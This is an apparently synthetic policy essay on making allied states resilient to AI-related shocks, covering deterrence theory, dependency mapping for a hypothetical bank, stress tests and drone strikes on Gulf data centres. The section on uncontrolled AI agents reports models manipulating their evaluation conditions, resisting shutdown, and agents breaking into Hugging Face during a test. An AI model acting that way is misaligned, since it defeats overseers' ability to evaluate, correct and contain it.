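# Making Allied States Resilient to AI-Related Shocks and Imposing Costs on Hostile or Rogue Actors

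## What the shocks are and what resilience and deterrence mean

States and their allies now rely on artificial intelligence (AI) in defence, public services and much of the economy, which exposes them to new losses. An AI-related shock is a sudden loss caused by an attack on AI systems, their failure or withdrawal, their misuse, or their effects on the economy. Governments can prepare by building resilience, so that vital functions keep going during a shock and recover after it. They can also identify and penalise the people behind a shock, and deter others from trying the same.

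The dependence has grown fast. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors. Private companies build many of the most advanced systems, while guarding against the risks remains mainly the state's job. This tension runs through *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank.

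### Five kinds of shock

The shocks differ in what breaks and in whether anyone is to blame.

- An attack on compute, meaning the chips, servers and power that train and run AI models. Strikes on data centres in the Gulf are an example.
- The failure or corruption of a model, which can go wrong by itself or because somebody has tampered with it. Automated trading systems, for instance, can react to one another and set off rapid market swings that nobody intended.
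- Provider withdrawal, the loss of an AI service because its supplier, or the supplier's government, stops access. A ministry that translates and plans with one foreign company's model would lose both functions on the day an export ban took effect.
- An AI-enabled attack, in which the AI works as it should, for the wrong user. A criminal gang might have it write thousands of fraudulent emails, each fitted to its recipient.
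- Economic disruption that AI causes, such as a wave of redundancies among clerks whose work a new model can do.

Provider withdrawal is awkward for allies to discuss because the supplier may be a friend. There is a precedent from June 1945, when French forces occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they withdrew. The economist Thomas Schelling tells this story in *The Art of Commitment* to show how much pressure a country can apply without quite provoking a fight. An ally that rents all its AI from one country is as dependent on its supplier as the French army was.

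A single event will often involve more than one kind of shock. A strike on a data centre may leave a provider with too few chips to serve all its customers, and the provider may then cut off foreign customers first. Two services from different companies can also fail together because both ran in the same building. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of safety, since one event can disable several supposedly separate systems, which is known as a common-cause failure.

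### Resilience, followed through one outage

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Suppose, for example, that a container port uses an AI system to assign ships to berths, cranes to ships and arrival times to lorries, and criminals want to lock the system and demand a ransom.

Resistance means acting before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. The port asks staff for a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password alone does not open the system, and it regularly pays specialists to look for weaknesses.

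Suppose the criminals get in anyway. Absorption is whatever keeps critical functions going while the disruption lasts. The port has divided its network into segments, and an automatic shutdown isolates the infected one before the malware reaches the cranes. Dispatchers switch to the fallback, a simpler system or manual procedure that takes over from the AI. In this case, they use radios and a berth plan that the office prints at the end of each shift. They work more slowly than the AI, but they only have to meet the port's continuity target, which sets the minimum level of service and the longest time it may be interrupted. This port's target might be to restore a third of normal traffic within four hours of a stoppage, with food, fuel and medicine first.

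Recovery restores normal work. Technicians wipe the infected computers and rebuild them from copies the port keeps offline, so nobody has to pay the ransom. Staff also have to enter two days of handwritten crane logs, because a scheduling system that restarts with outdated container locations will send lorries to the wrong places.

Adaptation changes the port so that the next shock does less harm. Managers report the break-in to a national body that warns other ports, renegotiate the contract with the software supplier, and drill the night shift on the radio procedure it had forgotten. The functions overlap. The offline copies are kept for recovery, but they also give criminals who know about them less reason to attack.

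The same scheme applies to shocks that involve no intruder, such as job losses. For these, Bengio and colleagues list monitoring of skills to flag occupations at risk (resist), unemployment insurance (absorb), retraining (recover) and lifelong-learning programmes (adapt).

An organisation's resilience depends on that of the organisations it relies on. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching work. The imaginary port could pass all its own tests and still stand idle because the railway's timetable ran on the same cloud service.

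How well these measures work against AI-related shocks is largely unknown. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence and took their examples from precedents that did not involve AI. They rate procedures for responding to cyberattacks as relatively mature and tools for detecting AI-generated content as nascent. Funding is also short, partly because the benefits are spread widely. For example, a port operator that buys a fallback bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to hospitals and supermarkets inland. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems totalled at most £4 million, while OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

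### Denial, punishment and cost imposition

Deterrence means keeping somebody from acting by making them fear the consequences. Schelling worked out much of the logic in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The theory starts from a distinction he draws in *The Diplomacy of Violence* between fending off an assault and making someone afraid to assault you. Force works even against weeds or floods, but a threat works only on somebody who has something to lose. Tami Davis Biddle, who wrote a guide to the theory's vocabulary, observes that academics understand the theory better than practitioners do, especially in the military.

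The distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment goes back to Glenn Snyder, whose *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) brought the two into one theory. Denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, while punishment threatens a penalty afterwards. In RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran*, the ability to reinforce an ally rapidly signals denial, and extra strike forces signal punishment. Threats to punish on someone else's behalf are hard to make believable. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, one of NATO's main problems in the Cold War was how to make the American threat to punish an invasion of Europe more credible.

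Cost imposition means penalizing attackers or forcing them to use more resources for the same result. It overlaps with both forms of deterrence, but it can still succeed after an attack begins, when deterrence has already failed. If every segment of the port's network needs a separate break-in, a determined gang may get through them all, but it will need more people and time for each port and so can attack fewer ports. A fine or seizure that comes too late to deter an attack may still leave the gang short of money for its next one.

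A rough formula keeps these apart. For an attacker who weighs gains against costs, the expected value of an attack is

*V = pG − C − qF*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *C* the cost of mounting the attack, *q* the chance of a penalty and *F* its size. Denial lowers *p*. Punishment raises the attacker's estimate of *q* and *F*. Cost imposition raises *C*, or takes *F* from the attacker in fact, whatever they had expected. The attack is worth making if *V* exceeds the value of holding back, which is not always zero. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 because their other options looked worse.

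### What a threat needs

*Credible Commitments* defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes. A threat deters a target only if the target notices it, believes it, can change course, and expects to avoid the costs by doing so.

Noticing a threat includes knowing which act would bring the penalty. Schelling compares vague commitments to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. Intruders do much the same when they copy a few files from a power company and map its control network some months later.

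Whether the target believes a threat depends on what the threatening state can do and whether it seems willing to do it. Lonergan (2025) adds in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that the penalty must affect something the target values, and that signals that require a sacrifice from the sender make the threat more credible.

The last two conditions are easier to forget. A government that cannot call off its hackers cannot comply, however much it fears the penalty. A target that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to hold back, which is why Schelling insists that every threat needs a matching assurance that restraint will avoid the penalty. Sanctions that stay in place whatever the target does lack that assurance. AI can also weaken it. Lonergan argues that a state's promise of restraint loses value if the state hands retaliation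 over to systems it cannot easily recall.

Narrow deterrent threats seem to work better than broad ones. Lonergan writes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular contexts. She expects a similar pattern with AI, and sees serious obstacles to deterring a rival from developing superintelligent AI at all, which is the aim of the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

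### Who is on the other side

A hostile actor is a state, or a group working for one, that sets out to harm another state or its allies. It has trade, officials and bank accounts that can be targeted, and usually someone who can call off an attack, so a threat against it can meet all the conditions for deterrence. The usual obstacle is proving that the state was involved. The Federation of American Scientists notes that states work through proxies, contractors and loosely affiliated volunteers so that they can plausibly deny involvement.

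Rogue actors are terrorist groups, criminal groups and isolated states that act outside accepted rules. Their motives and vulnerabilities differ. A ransomware gang wants money and fears arrest. An isolated state has leaders who can be threatened, but it may have little trade left to cut off. A terrorist group may welcome retaliation because it brings recruits. After the attacks of September 2001, scholars began to ask whether deterrence could work on such opponents, and they had to extend the theory to cover them. The research firm NSI (2024) reviews four of the resulting models, including triadic deterrence, in which a state puts pressure on the government that shelters a group.

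An uncontrolled AI agent is an AI system acting beyond what its developer or operator authorised. Schelling, writing about drivers who contest a junction, remarked that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." An AI agent may be able to understand a threat, but nobody has shown that it has anything to lose. People disagree about whether AI systems can be threat actors in their own right. The Federation of American Scientists discusses controlled demonstrations in which some models with broad goals manipulated the conditions of their evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that the settings were artificial and may have encouraged the behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which makes the question of motive less pressing for defenders. They have to stop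 such an agent by cutting off its access or its compute, though the company or person who set it running can still be penalised.

In the first hours of an attack, defenders may not know which of these they are facing. A break-in by a runaway AI agent can look like a state operation, and a state's proxy can be mistaken for a criminal gang.

### Why resilience and penalties belong in one plan

Invented figures for the port attack show how resilience and penalties work together. The criminals put their chance of success at one half and the ransom at £10 million. The break-in costs them £1 million, and they see a 20 per cent chance of a penalty equivalent to losing £5 million, so the attack has an expected value of £3 million. Resilience, in the form of offline copies that halve the ransom the port would pay, cuts that value to £0.5 million. If better police work doubles the chance of a penalty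 instead, the value falls to £2 million. The attack is still profitable in either case, but with both measures in place the criminals expect to lose £0.5 million.

Resilience also makes the threat of a penalty more believable. Schelling points out that credibility depends partly on how much the adversary can hurt in return, and a government whose hospitals would stop working under a counter-attack will hesitate to punish anyone. A working fallback also gives ministers time to wait for proof before they accuse another state. But resilience and deterrence can conflict. Technicians who wipe the port's servers to reopen by morning may destroy the evidence of who broke in, unless someone has told them beforehand to copy the disks.

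Threats of punishment cannot prevent some losses. When a model fails by itself or hiring slumps, there is no culprit to penalise. Organisations hit by accident cannot deter an attack either, because nobody aimed it at them. The NotPetya malware, for example, spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target, which the Federation of American Scientists cites as a case of escalating consequences.

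Attackers also adapt. If one port becomes a poor target, the gang may just move along the coast to the next one, and if that port belongs to an ally, the alliance has gained little. The 2022 US National Defense Strategy addressed the wider problem through what it called integrated deterrence. *The Space Enterprise and Integrated Deterrence* (Mazarr, Langeland and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the idea that allies who coordinate their forces, policies and other instruments of power can deter more than each could alone.

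## Finding what depends on AI, setting continuity targets and testing them

Planning for resilience starts with finding out which vital functions would stop if an AI system failed. A government or company lists its vital functions, traces everything each one needs to run, and looks for single events that could disable several of those things at once. It then sets a continuity target for each function before buying a fallback, because without a target it cannot tell whether the fallback is enough. Finally, it chooses a fallback that can meet the target and tests it.

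### Tracing a function to what it needs

The list should consist of functions, such as paying pensions on the due date, with computer systems left for the next step. People need the pension, and there may be several ways to pay it. One way to rank the functions is by who would be harmed if each stopped for an hour, a day or a week.

Take an imaginary bank whose vital function is approving card payments. An AI model checks every payment for signs of fraud before the bank approves it. The bank keeps a second model, from a different company, in case the first one fails. Tracing both models gives this map:

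| What it needs | Main fraud model | Backup fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | American developer | French developer |
| Compute | American cloud company, London data centre | Same company, same data centre |
| Power | One substation, one set of generators | Same |
| Networks | Two fibre routes | One of the same two routes |
| Other suppliers | Card network, customer-records software | Same |
| Skilled staff | Four engineers | Two of the same four |

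Filling in such a table is slow. The bank knows whom it pays, but it has to ask the French developer which company's computers run the backup model. Some AI will be missing from the purchase records, such as when a software supplier adds a model to a product the bank already uses. In a speech published by the Bank of England, Oakes said that AI tools can map a firm's systems and spot dependencies that might otherwise go undetected, though she also warned that AI may help attackers. A finished map would also be useful to an attacker, so the bank should restrict who can read it.

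Suppliers deserve particular attention. Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that more than 40 per cent of the cyber incidents reported to the regulator last year involved a third party, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*.

### Looking for common-cause failures

The bank has two AI suppliers, but the table shows that this gives it little protection. A power fault at one data centre would stop both models. An American export order might do the same, because the French model runs on an American company's computers.

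Suppose a model and its backup run in the same building, and each is out of service 1 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each model's downtime comes from faults in the shared building, the figure rises to about 0.11 per cent, or more than nine hours a year. Moving the backup to another building would prevent more of these outages than adding a third supplier in the same one.

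UK banks had a failure of this kind on 20 October 2026, when part of Google Cloud went down. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, lists Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among the banks whose customers reported problems. Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, an adviser's article that relies on press reports, traces the outage to a power fault in one of Google's London zones. The outage also disrupted courts and websites. A much larger failure is possible. According to Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn*, the Cyber Monitoring Centre put the potential loss from a UK cloud outage at up to £1.7 billion and said the exposure was concentrated in a few places.

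No single bank can see all of these shared dependencies. UK Finance, a trade body, notes that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is also looking at common software components, telecoms, energy and the developers of frontier models. A provider that shuts down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms at once, just as an attack on it could. In the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee added that AI is deepening the links between financial firms because they use the same technologies and providers. In practice, a regulator or government has to compare the firms' maps. The UK has taken a step in this direction. Neely reports that since July 2026 its financial regulators have directly overseen four cloud providers, including Google Cloud.

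### Setting the continuity target

The target should be based on the harm an interruption would cause. Our bank might decide that it must be approving at least 70 per cent of its normal card payments within two hours of any failure, because many customers carry no cash and will soon need food, fuel or a train home. The bank should not base the target on how fast its engineers can currently repair the system, because then any speed they can manage would look acceptable.

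UK financial regulators call much the same thing an "impact tolerance". The Financial Policy Committee revised its tolerance for payments across the whole system after a test in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Because a first target is a guess, a test is a good reason to change it.

Suppliers' promised recovery times have to fit the target. If the cloud company is contracted to restore service within eight hours, the bank's two-hour target depends entirely on the fallback.

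When AI agents break into a network, the firm may also have to interrupt its own service by cancelling the credentials its systems use or taking those systems offline. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) points out that such steps can push a service past its impact tolerance. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand how long an interruption it would accept to contain an attack, and who may order one. Other firms need to know what it decides. In a UK exercise in 2018, firms differed widely in their willingness to suspend services, which FIN's *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise* (2019) notes could have significant knock-on effects.

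Who may give the order is a harder question for public authorities. Firefighters may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson (2026) notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that cutting off a data centre because somebody thinks an AI agent inside it is disrupting the local water supply is much more complicated. He advises state and local governments to check their powers before an incident.

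### Choosing a fallback

For fraud checks, the bank could fall back on fixed rules. It would approve small payments at shops the customer has used before, decline large payments abroad, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. More fraud would get through, so the bank has to decide in advance how much it will accept. The rules should run on computers in a different building, and the people who maintain them should not be the same four engineers.

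This fallback does not help if intruders have taken over the bank's main systems. For that case, the Bank of England is working with banks on "bare metal" recovery, which means keeping entirely independent systems that can take over from the main ones. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, as saying that it is no longer enough to assume attackers will not get through. Neely cites the online bank Monzo, which has built a completely separate backup bank.

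Backups warrant the same suspicion. In draft guidance of November 2026, UK regulators expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that intruders may have tampered with, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026). Offline copies like the port's in the earlier example are safe only if technicians made them before the break-in.

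Sometimes it is easier to reduce the harm than to restore the function. One lesson the Bank of England drew from its 2022 test was that firms should plan other ways to deliver a failed payment and ways to soften the effects of the failure, such as offering credit. A customer whose wages have not arrived can still buy groceries with an automatic overdraft.

Jackson accepts that fallbacks may be less efficient than the AI and expensive to maintain alongside it, but he warns that failures will be extremely difficult to deal with if a system has been redesigned so that it cannot work at all without AI.

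### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The map shows what could fail, but it does not show which weakness to fix first. For this the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula that is familiar in national security:

*Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence*

Threat covers the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that follows. In one of the report's examples, polio vaccination left far fewer people open to infection, so the overall risk fell sharply even though the virus still existed.

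For the bank's card payments, the threat might be a gang that uses AI agents to break into banks and demand ransoms. The vulnerability is that both fraud models share a building and several staff, and the consequence is that customers cannot pay for things. Halving any one of these factors halves their product, so the bank should look for the one it can halve most cheaply. It has little influence over gangs, but it can reduce the vulnerability by moving the backup model, and the fixed rules reduce the consequence of a failure, whatever its cause.

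The Federation warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, because the factors affect one another. Attackers adapt to defences. For example, fraudsters who learn the bank's fixed rules may save their stolen cards for the day of an outage. The rules, which reduce the consequence of an outage, would then also increase the threat.

The formula doesn't work well for accidents. A model that fails by itself has no intentions, so on a strict reading the threat and the risk are both zero, even though customers are affected just as badly as they would be by an attack. For such cases the Federation turns to two older theories that partly disagree. In normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so closely linked that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. In one of his examples,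 two faults together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. The theory of high-reliability organisations, which grew out of studies of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, is more hopeful. According to this theory, constant testing, learning from small failures and letting front-line staff stop the work can keep even dangerous systems safe.

The Federation finds some merit in both theories but doubts that the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew will transfer easily to AI. AI systems span many organisations, act quickly and are hard to inspect, and people may pay less attention to them as they become more reliable. The bank can still apply both theories by letting the engineer on duty switch to the fixed rules without consulting a director first, and by assuming that its map of what depends on AI is incomplete.

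### How much resilience is worth buying

In a paper for RAND, Jackson argues that countries compete on what they gain from AI minus the harm it does them. After a short race to get advanced AI first, these gains and losses build up year after year. Following Perrow, he expects damaging incidents to keep happening, so a country that loses less to them could overtake one that started earlier. He finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies include measures against AI risk but do not treat the ability to manage it as a source of national advantage.

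He describes four possible futures. In all of them, AI brings large benefits, but they differ in how much harm it does to the world as a whole.

1. Large net benefit: incidents are mostly small and stay within the organisation that caused them.
2. Small net benefit: incidents are bigger or more frequent, and they use up much of the gain.
3. Small net cost: frequent incidents spread through whole industries or countries, and they cost more than AI brings in.
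4. Large net cost: the damage is close to catastrophic, and countries suffer again and again from incidents that others caused.

Resilience matters more with each successive future on the list. In the first it protects a profit margin, and by the fourth the survival of a firm or a country may depend on it.

Jackson sketches two curves for the middle futures to show how a small difference can add up. A runner-up adopts AI later than the leader but loses 5 per cent less to incidents, and for simplicity both sides' losses stay constant. The curves and the numbers that follow are invented.

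Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 95, so that it nets 5. The later adopter also gains 100 but loses only 90.25, so it nets 9.75. If *G* is the yearly gain, *L* the leader's yearly loss and *h* its head start, the later adopter draws level at a time *t* after the leader began, where

*(G − 0.95L)(t − h) = (G − L)t*, which gives *t/h = (G − 0.95L) / 0.05L*

With these numbers, it overtakes the leader after about 2.05 times the head start, counted from when the leader started. For a four-year head start, that is a little over eight years.

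The result depends heavily on how much harm AI does. If the leader loses only 20 a year, it nets 80 and the later adopter nets 81. Overtaking then takes 81 times the head start, or 324 years in the same example. A 5 per cent advantage is decisive only when AI does nearly as much harm as good. In Jackson's third future, where the leader is losing money, the later adopter is ahead from its first day. A country that never adopts AI is also ahead, unless other countries' incidents reach it, as Jackson expects they would.

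His illustration leaves out the cost of the resilience measures. In the first example, losing 5 per cent less saves 4.75 a year. If the measures cost 2 a year, the later adopter nets 7.75 and needs about 2.8 times the head start to catch up. If they cost 4, it needs about 7.7 times, and at 4.75 or more it never catches up. When losses are only 20, the saving is 1 a year, so a programme that costs more than 1 a year makes the country poorer.

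Two other assumptions favour the later adopter. The first is that it suffers no harm from AI while it waits, although Jackson expects incidents to cross borders. If the leader's accidents cost the later adopter 2 a year during the wait, the 2.05 rises to about 2.5. The second is that the leader does not buy the same protection. It could do so after seeing its losses, and would then keep its lead. In the later adopter's favour, Jackson points out that the winner of the sprint has large development costs to pay off and that latecomers can learn from its mistakes. He does not claim to have measured the 5 per cent, so the argument supports spending on resilience but does not establish how much to spend.

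The same reasoning works for a single function. If the bank expects one serious outage every five years, costing £10 million each time, a fallback that halves the damage is worth up to £1 million a year to it. Its customers and other banks would also benefit. But the bank may not invest in the fallback if it fears that disruption will spread to it anyway from a poorly protected neighbour. Jackson recalls that scholars raised this worry about infrastructure companies after the attacks of September 2001, when the suggested answer was for businesses to work together. He adds that regional or national leadership could also help.

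### What exercises have found

The UK's financial authorities were rehearsing large failures long before they worried about AI. In November 2018, the Treasury, the regulators and 29 of the most important financial firms and market operators worked through a prolonged and broad cyberattack in real time. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) reports that firms afterwards also considered how they would cope with a long outage at one of the world's most important banks. The findings were largely positive, apart from weaknesses such as disagreement about suspending services. Later exercises were more demanding. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) involved 50 regulated firms over two days, and the scenario for its *SIMEX 24* (2024) was an infrastructure failure that required a total shutdown.

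The Bank also runs stress tests, in which firms model the effects of a disruption instead of acting out their response. In 2022, providers and users of a UK retail payments scheme worked on a scenario in which payment data could no longer be trusted. The 2024 test covered the wholesale services that financial firms provide to one another. It showed that firms needed to better understand their own part in keeping the system stable, and what happens when they disconnect from a shared service to protect themselves. A bank that cuts a link to keep out malware may also stop payments that others are waiting for.

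The test that began in April 2026 is more relevant here because its scenario is the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank expects to publish the findings in summer 2027.

Fewer tests have treated AI itself as the source of disruption. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank said it would test whether AI systems might all sell at once during a market fall and make it worse. This would be a common-cause failure even if the firms shared no supplier or building, because their models would react alike. A separate exercise on private markets, due to finish in 2027, includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a global recession. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering AI for the next exercise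 in that series but has not decided.

Allies have also practised together. On 18 May 2026, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, rehearsed their response to a cyberattack on all seven countries at once. HM Treasury's notice, *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), calls the exercise a success but gives no findings, so outsiders cannot judge what worked. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in October the group's finance ministers approved discussion exercises on frontier AI.

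In a November 2026 simulation by the Defence, Security and Resilience Lab, many plans that organisations had carefully designed in isolation "fell apart when put into practice", according to Rathi. Some firms could not be confident that their essential services would survive a severe disruption, partly because they relied on suppliers they had not properly tested.

### How a test can mislead

Organisers usually write the scenario in advance, which removes much of the difficulty. Participants who know they are in a cyber exercise do not have to spend hours working out whether the fault is a power cut, a bad software update or an intruder. The script also sets the pace, and an exercise that introduces one new development every hour prepares participants for a slower opponent than they may now face. According to A&O Shearman, attackers can now use frontier models to turn a newly published software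 fix into a working attack within hours, and AI agents then try many routes at the same time.

Advance warning also makes the results look better than they otherwise would. The 2018 exercise followed many months of preparation and took place on a set day. When staff know the date, the best engineers will be at their desks and the contact lists will be up to date. The imaginary bank would learn more from a test on an unannounced night, with two of its four engineers told not to take part. The results also depend on which firms take part. Firms join the Bank of England's stress tests voluntarily, and those that volunteer may be better prepared than the rest.

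Live attacks on real systems avoid some of these problems. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* describes a scheme called CBEST, in which an accredited company tries to get through a firm's defences using methods based on current threats. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this with the American focus on discussion exercises. In 2025 the UK tests were still finding gaps in firms' basic defences, which participants in a discussion could easily overlook. But a simulated break-in mainly tests whether a firm can keep attackers out or catch them, and provides little evidence of whether the firm could run on its fallback for three days.

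The test has to put the fallback under a full load. Suppose the bank's fixed rules send 2 per cent of payments to human reviewers, each of whom can check 20 an hour. On a quiet Sunday night, with 15,000 payments an hour, the rules send 300 to review, which 15 reviewers can handle. A test that night goes well, and the bank reports that its fallback works. On a Friday before Christmas, with 300,000 payments an hour, the rules send 6,000 to review, and the bank would need 300 reviewers. If it employs 30, most of the customers whose payments need review will be left waiting at the till.

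Someone judging the bank's work should therefore ask when the fallback last handled a full day of real payments at a busy time of year, how long the switch took, whether the suppliers took part, and which of the faults found then are still unfixed.

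## Protecting and dispersing data centres

The imaginary bank could make its card payments safer by moving its backup fraud model to another building. The companies that train and run the largest AI models have far fewer buildings to choose from, and an enemy can find most of them on a map. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and six months later Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. Governments and companies can make such sites harder to hit or quicker to repair, or reduce the harm from losing one.

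### Why large AI sites are exposed

Data centres are vulnerable mainly because they are large, immobile and made up of interdependent systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, which appeared after Ukrainian drones disabled three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex. An ordinary data centre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet (just over 9,000 square metres), and sites for the most capable AI can be much larger. Most stand above ground. "They're on Google Maps," Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Their guards, fences and cameras are designed to keep out intruders and cannot stop a missile.

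An attacker can also stop the chips by cutting off their power or cooling. The densest AI servers draw too much electricity for air to cool them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) puts the limit at about 100 kilowatts per rack, above which servers need liquid cooling. Older data centres are difficult to convert to liquid cooling, so a country that loses an AI site cannot simply move the work to the nearest ordinary data centre.

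Replacing the chips may require another government's permission. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the broadest access to American AI chips in the Gulf. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), a US rule of July 2026 lets the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 buy advanced chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they will have to apply to the US export-control agency for a licence unless they have become American companies, and the rule does not explain what becoming American involves. If a strike destroyed their chips in May 2027, they could need a US licence to replace them.

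### The strikes on Amazon's sites

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

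Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones", which are separate clusters of one or more data centres. The zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can pass between them quickly (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). If a fire or power cut stops one zone, the others are supposed to take over. In the UAE, the drones badly impaired two of the three zones. The third kept running, although some of its services were also affected.

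Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* describes Amazon's first response. While Amazon repaired the buildings, its engineers changed software to restore what they could without the damaged sites. They gave priority to storage and database services because many other services depend on them. Amazon advised customers to back up their data immediately, restore from copies in other regions and consider moving their workloads there. The outage disrupted some banking, but AP described the effects at the time as localised and limited.

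That proved too hopeful. In April, damage to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work on the other two zones continues. Amazon plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

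Most customers recovered by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach to another region. Amazon began recommending that customers leave Bahrain after the first zone was hit in March, and most had left before the second failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Keeping copies in two Bahraini zones was a sensible precaution against fire, but a customer who did so could still lose both copies. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same night, many more customers would have had no time to move their data.

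The public record of the damage may be incomplete. The German broadcaster DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

### Iran's threats and the Emirati response

In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology firms and G42. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Their video showed a map of its supposed location, which was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. Iran had not carried out its threat against Stargate UAE by late October.

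Iran renewed its threats that month, when its security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Mehr News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional states against anti-Iran use of AI* reports that the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments, funds and companies to give no money, equity, land or energy to AI firms that assist military aggression, and threatened coercive action against anyone who did.

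The UAE has been reconsidering its plan to build 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity on a single site of 26 square kilometres, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Under the new plan, most of the project would move to a network of sites around the country, some underground, and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains. Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the plan is to a final decision or how it would affect costs and timing. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

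Sources disagree about whether Iran's attacks have deterred investors. Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* argues that the attacks were meant to unnerve global investors and failed, but most of the evidence for this concerns money that companies had already committed. According to EnterpriseAM, construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf was continuing without broad stoppages by late October, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Only $2 billion of the more than $10 billion of Gulf investment that Microsoft announced up to 2030 was new. The consultant Tahir Gok says several international developers have told him that their boards are now more cautious about committing more money. Attacks can therefore affect where companies build new data centres even if they don't abandon existing ones.

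### AI capability as something physical

Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories treat a country's AI capability as a physical resource that rivals can degrade, and compare it to air power. A country that flies foreign aircraft from borrowed airfields may have a strong air force, but it loses that strength if others withhold spare parts or access to the runways.

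The model adds up the compute of the cabinets in each data centre, then of the data centres in each country. It treats the national total as the basis of a country's power in AI. Each cabinet holds 32 AI chips that can each perform 4 petaFLOPS, or four million billion calculations a second, so a cabinet can perform 128 petaFLOPS. Chips, electricity and water limit how much compute a country can use, and it also needs data and skilled workers to train new AI models.

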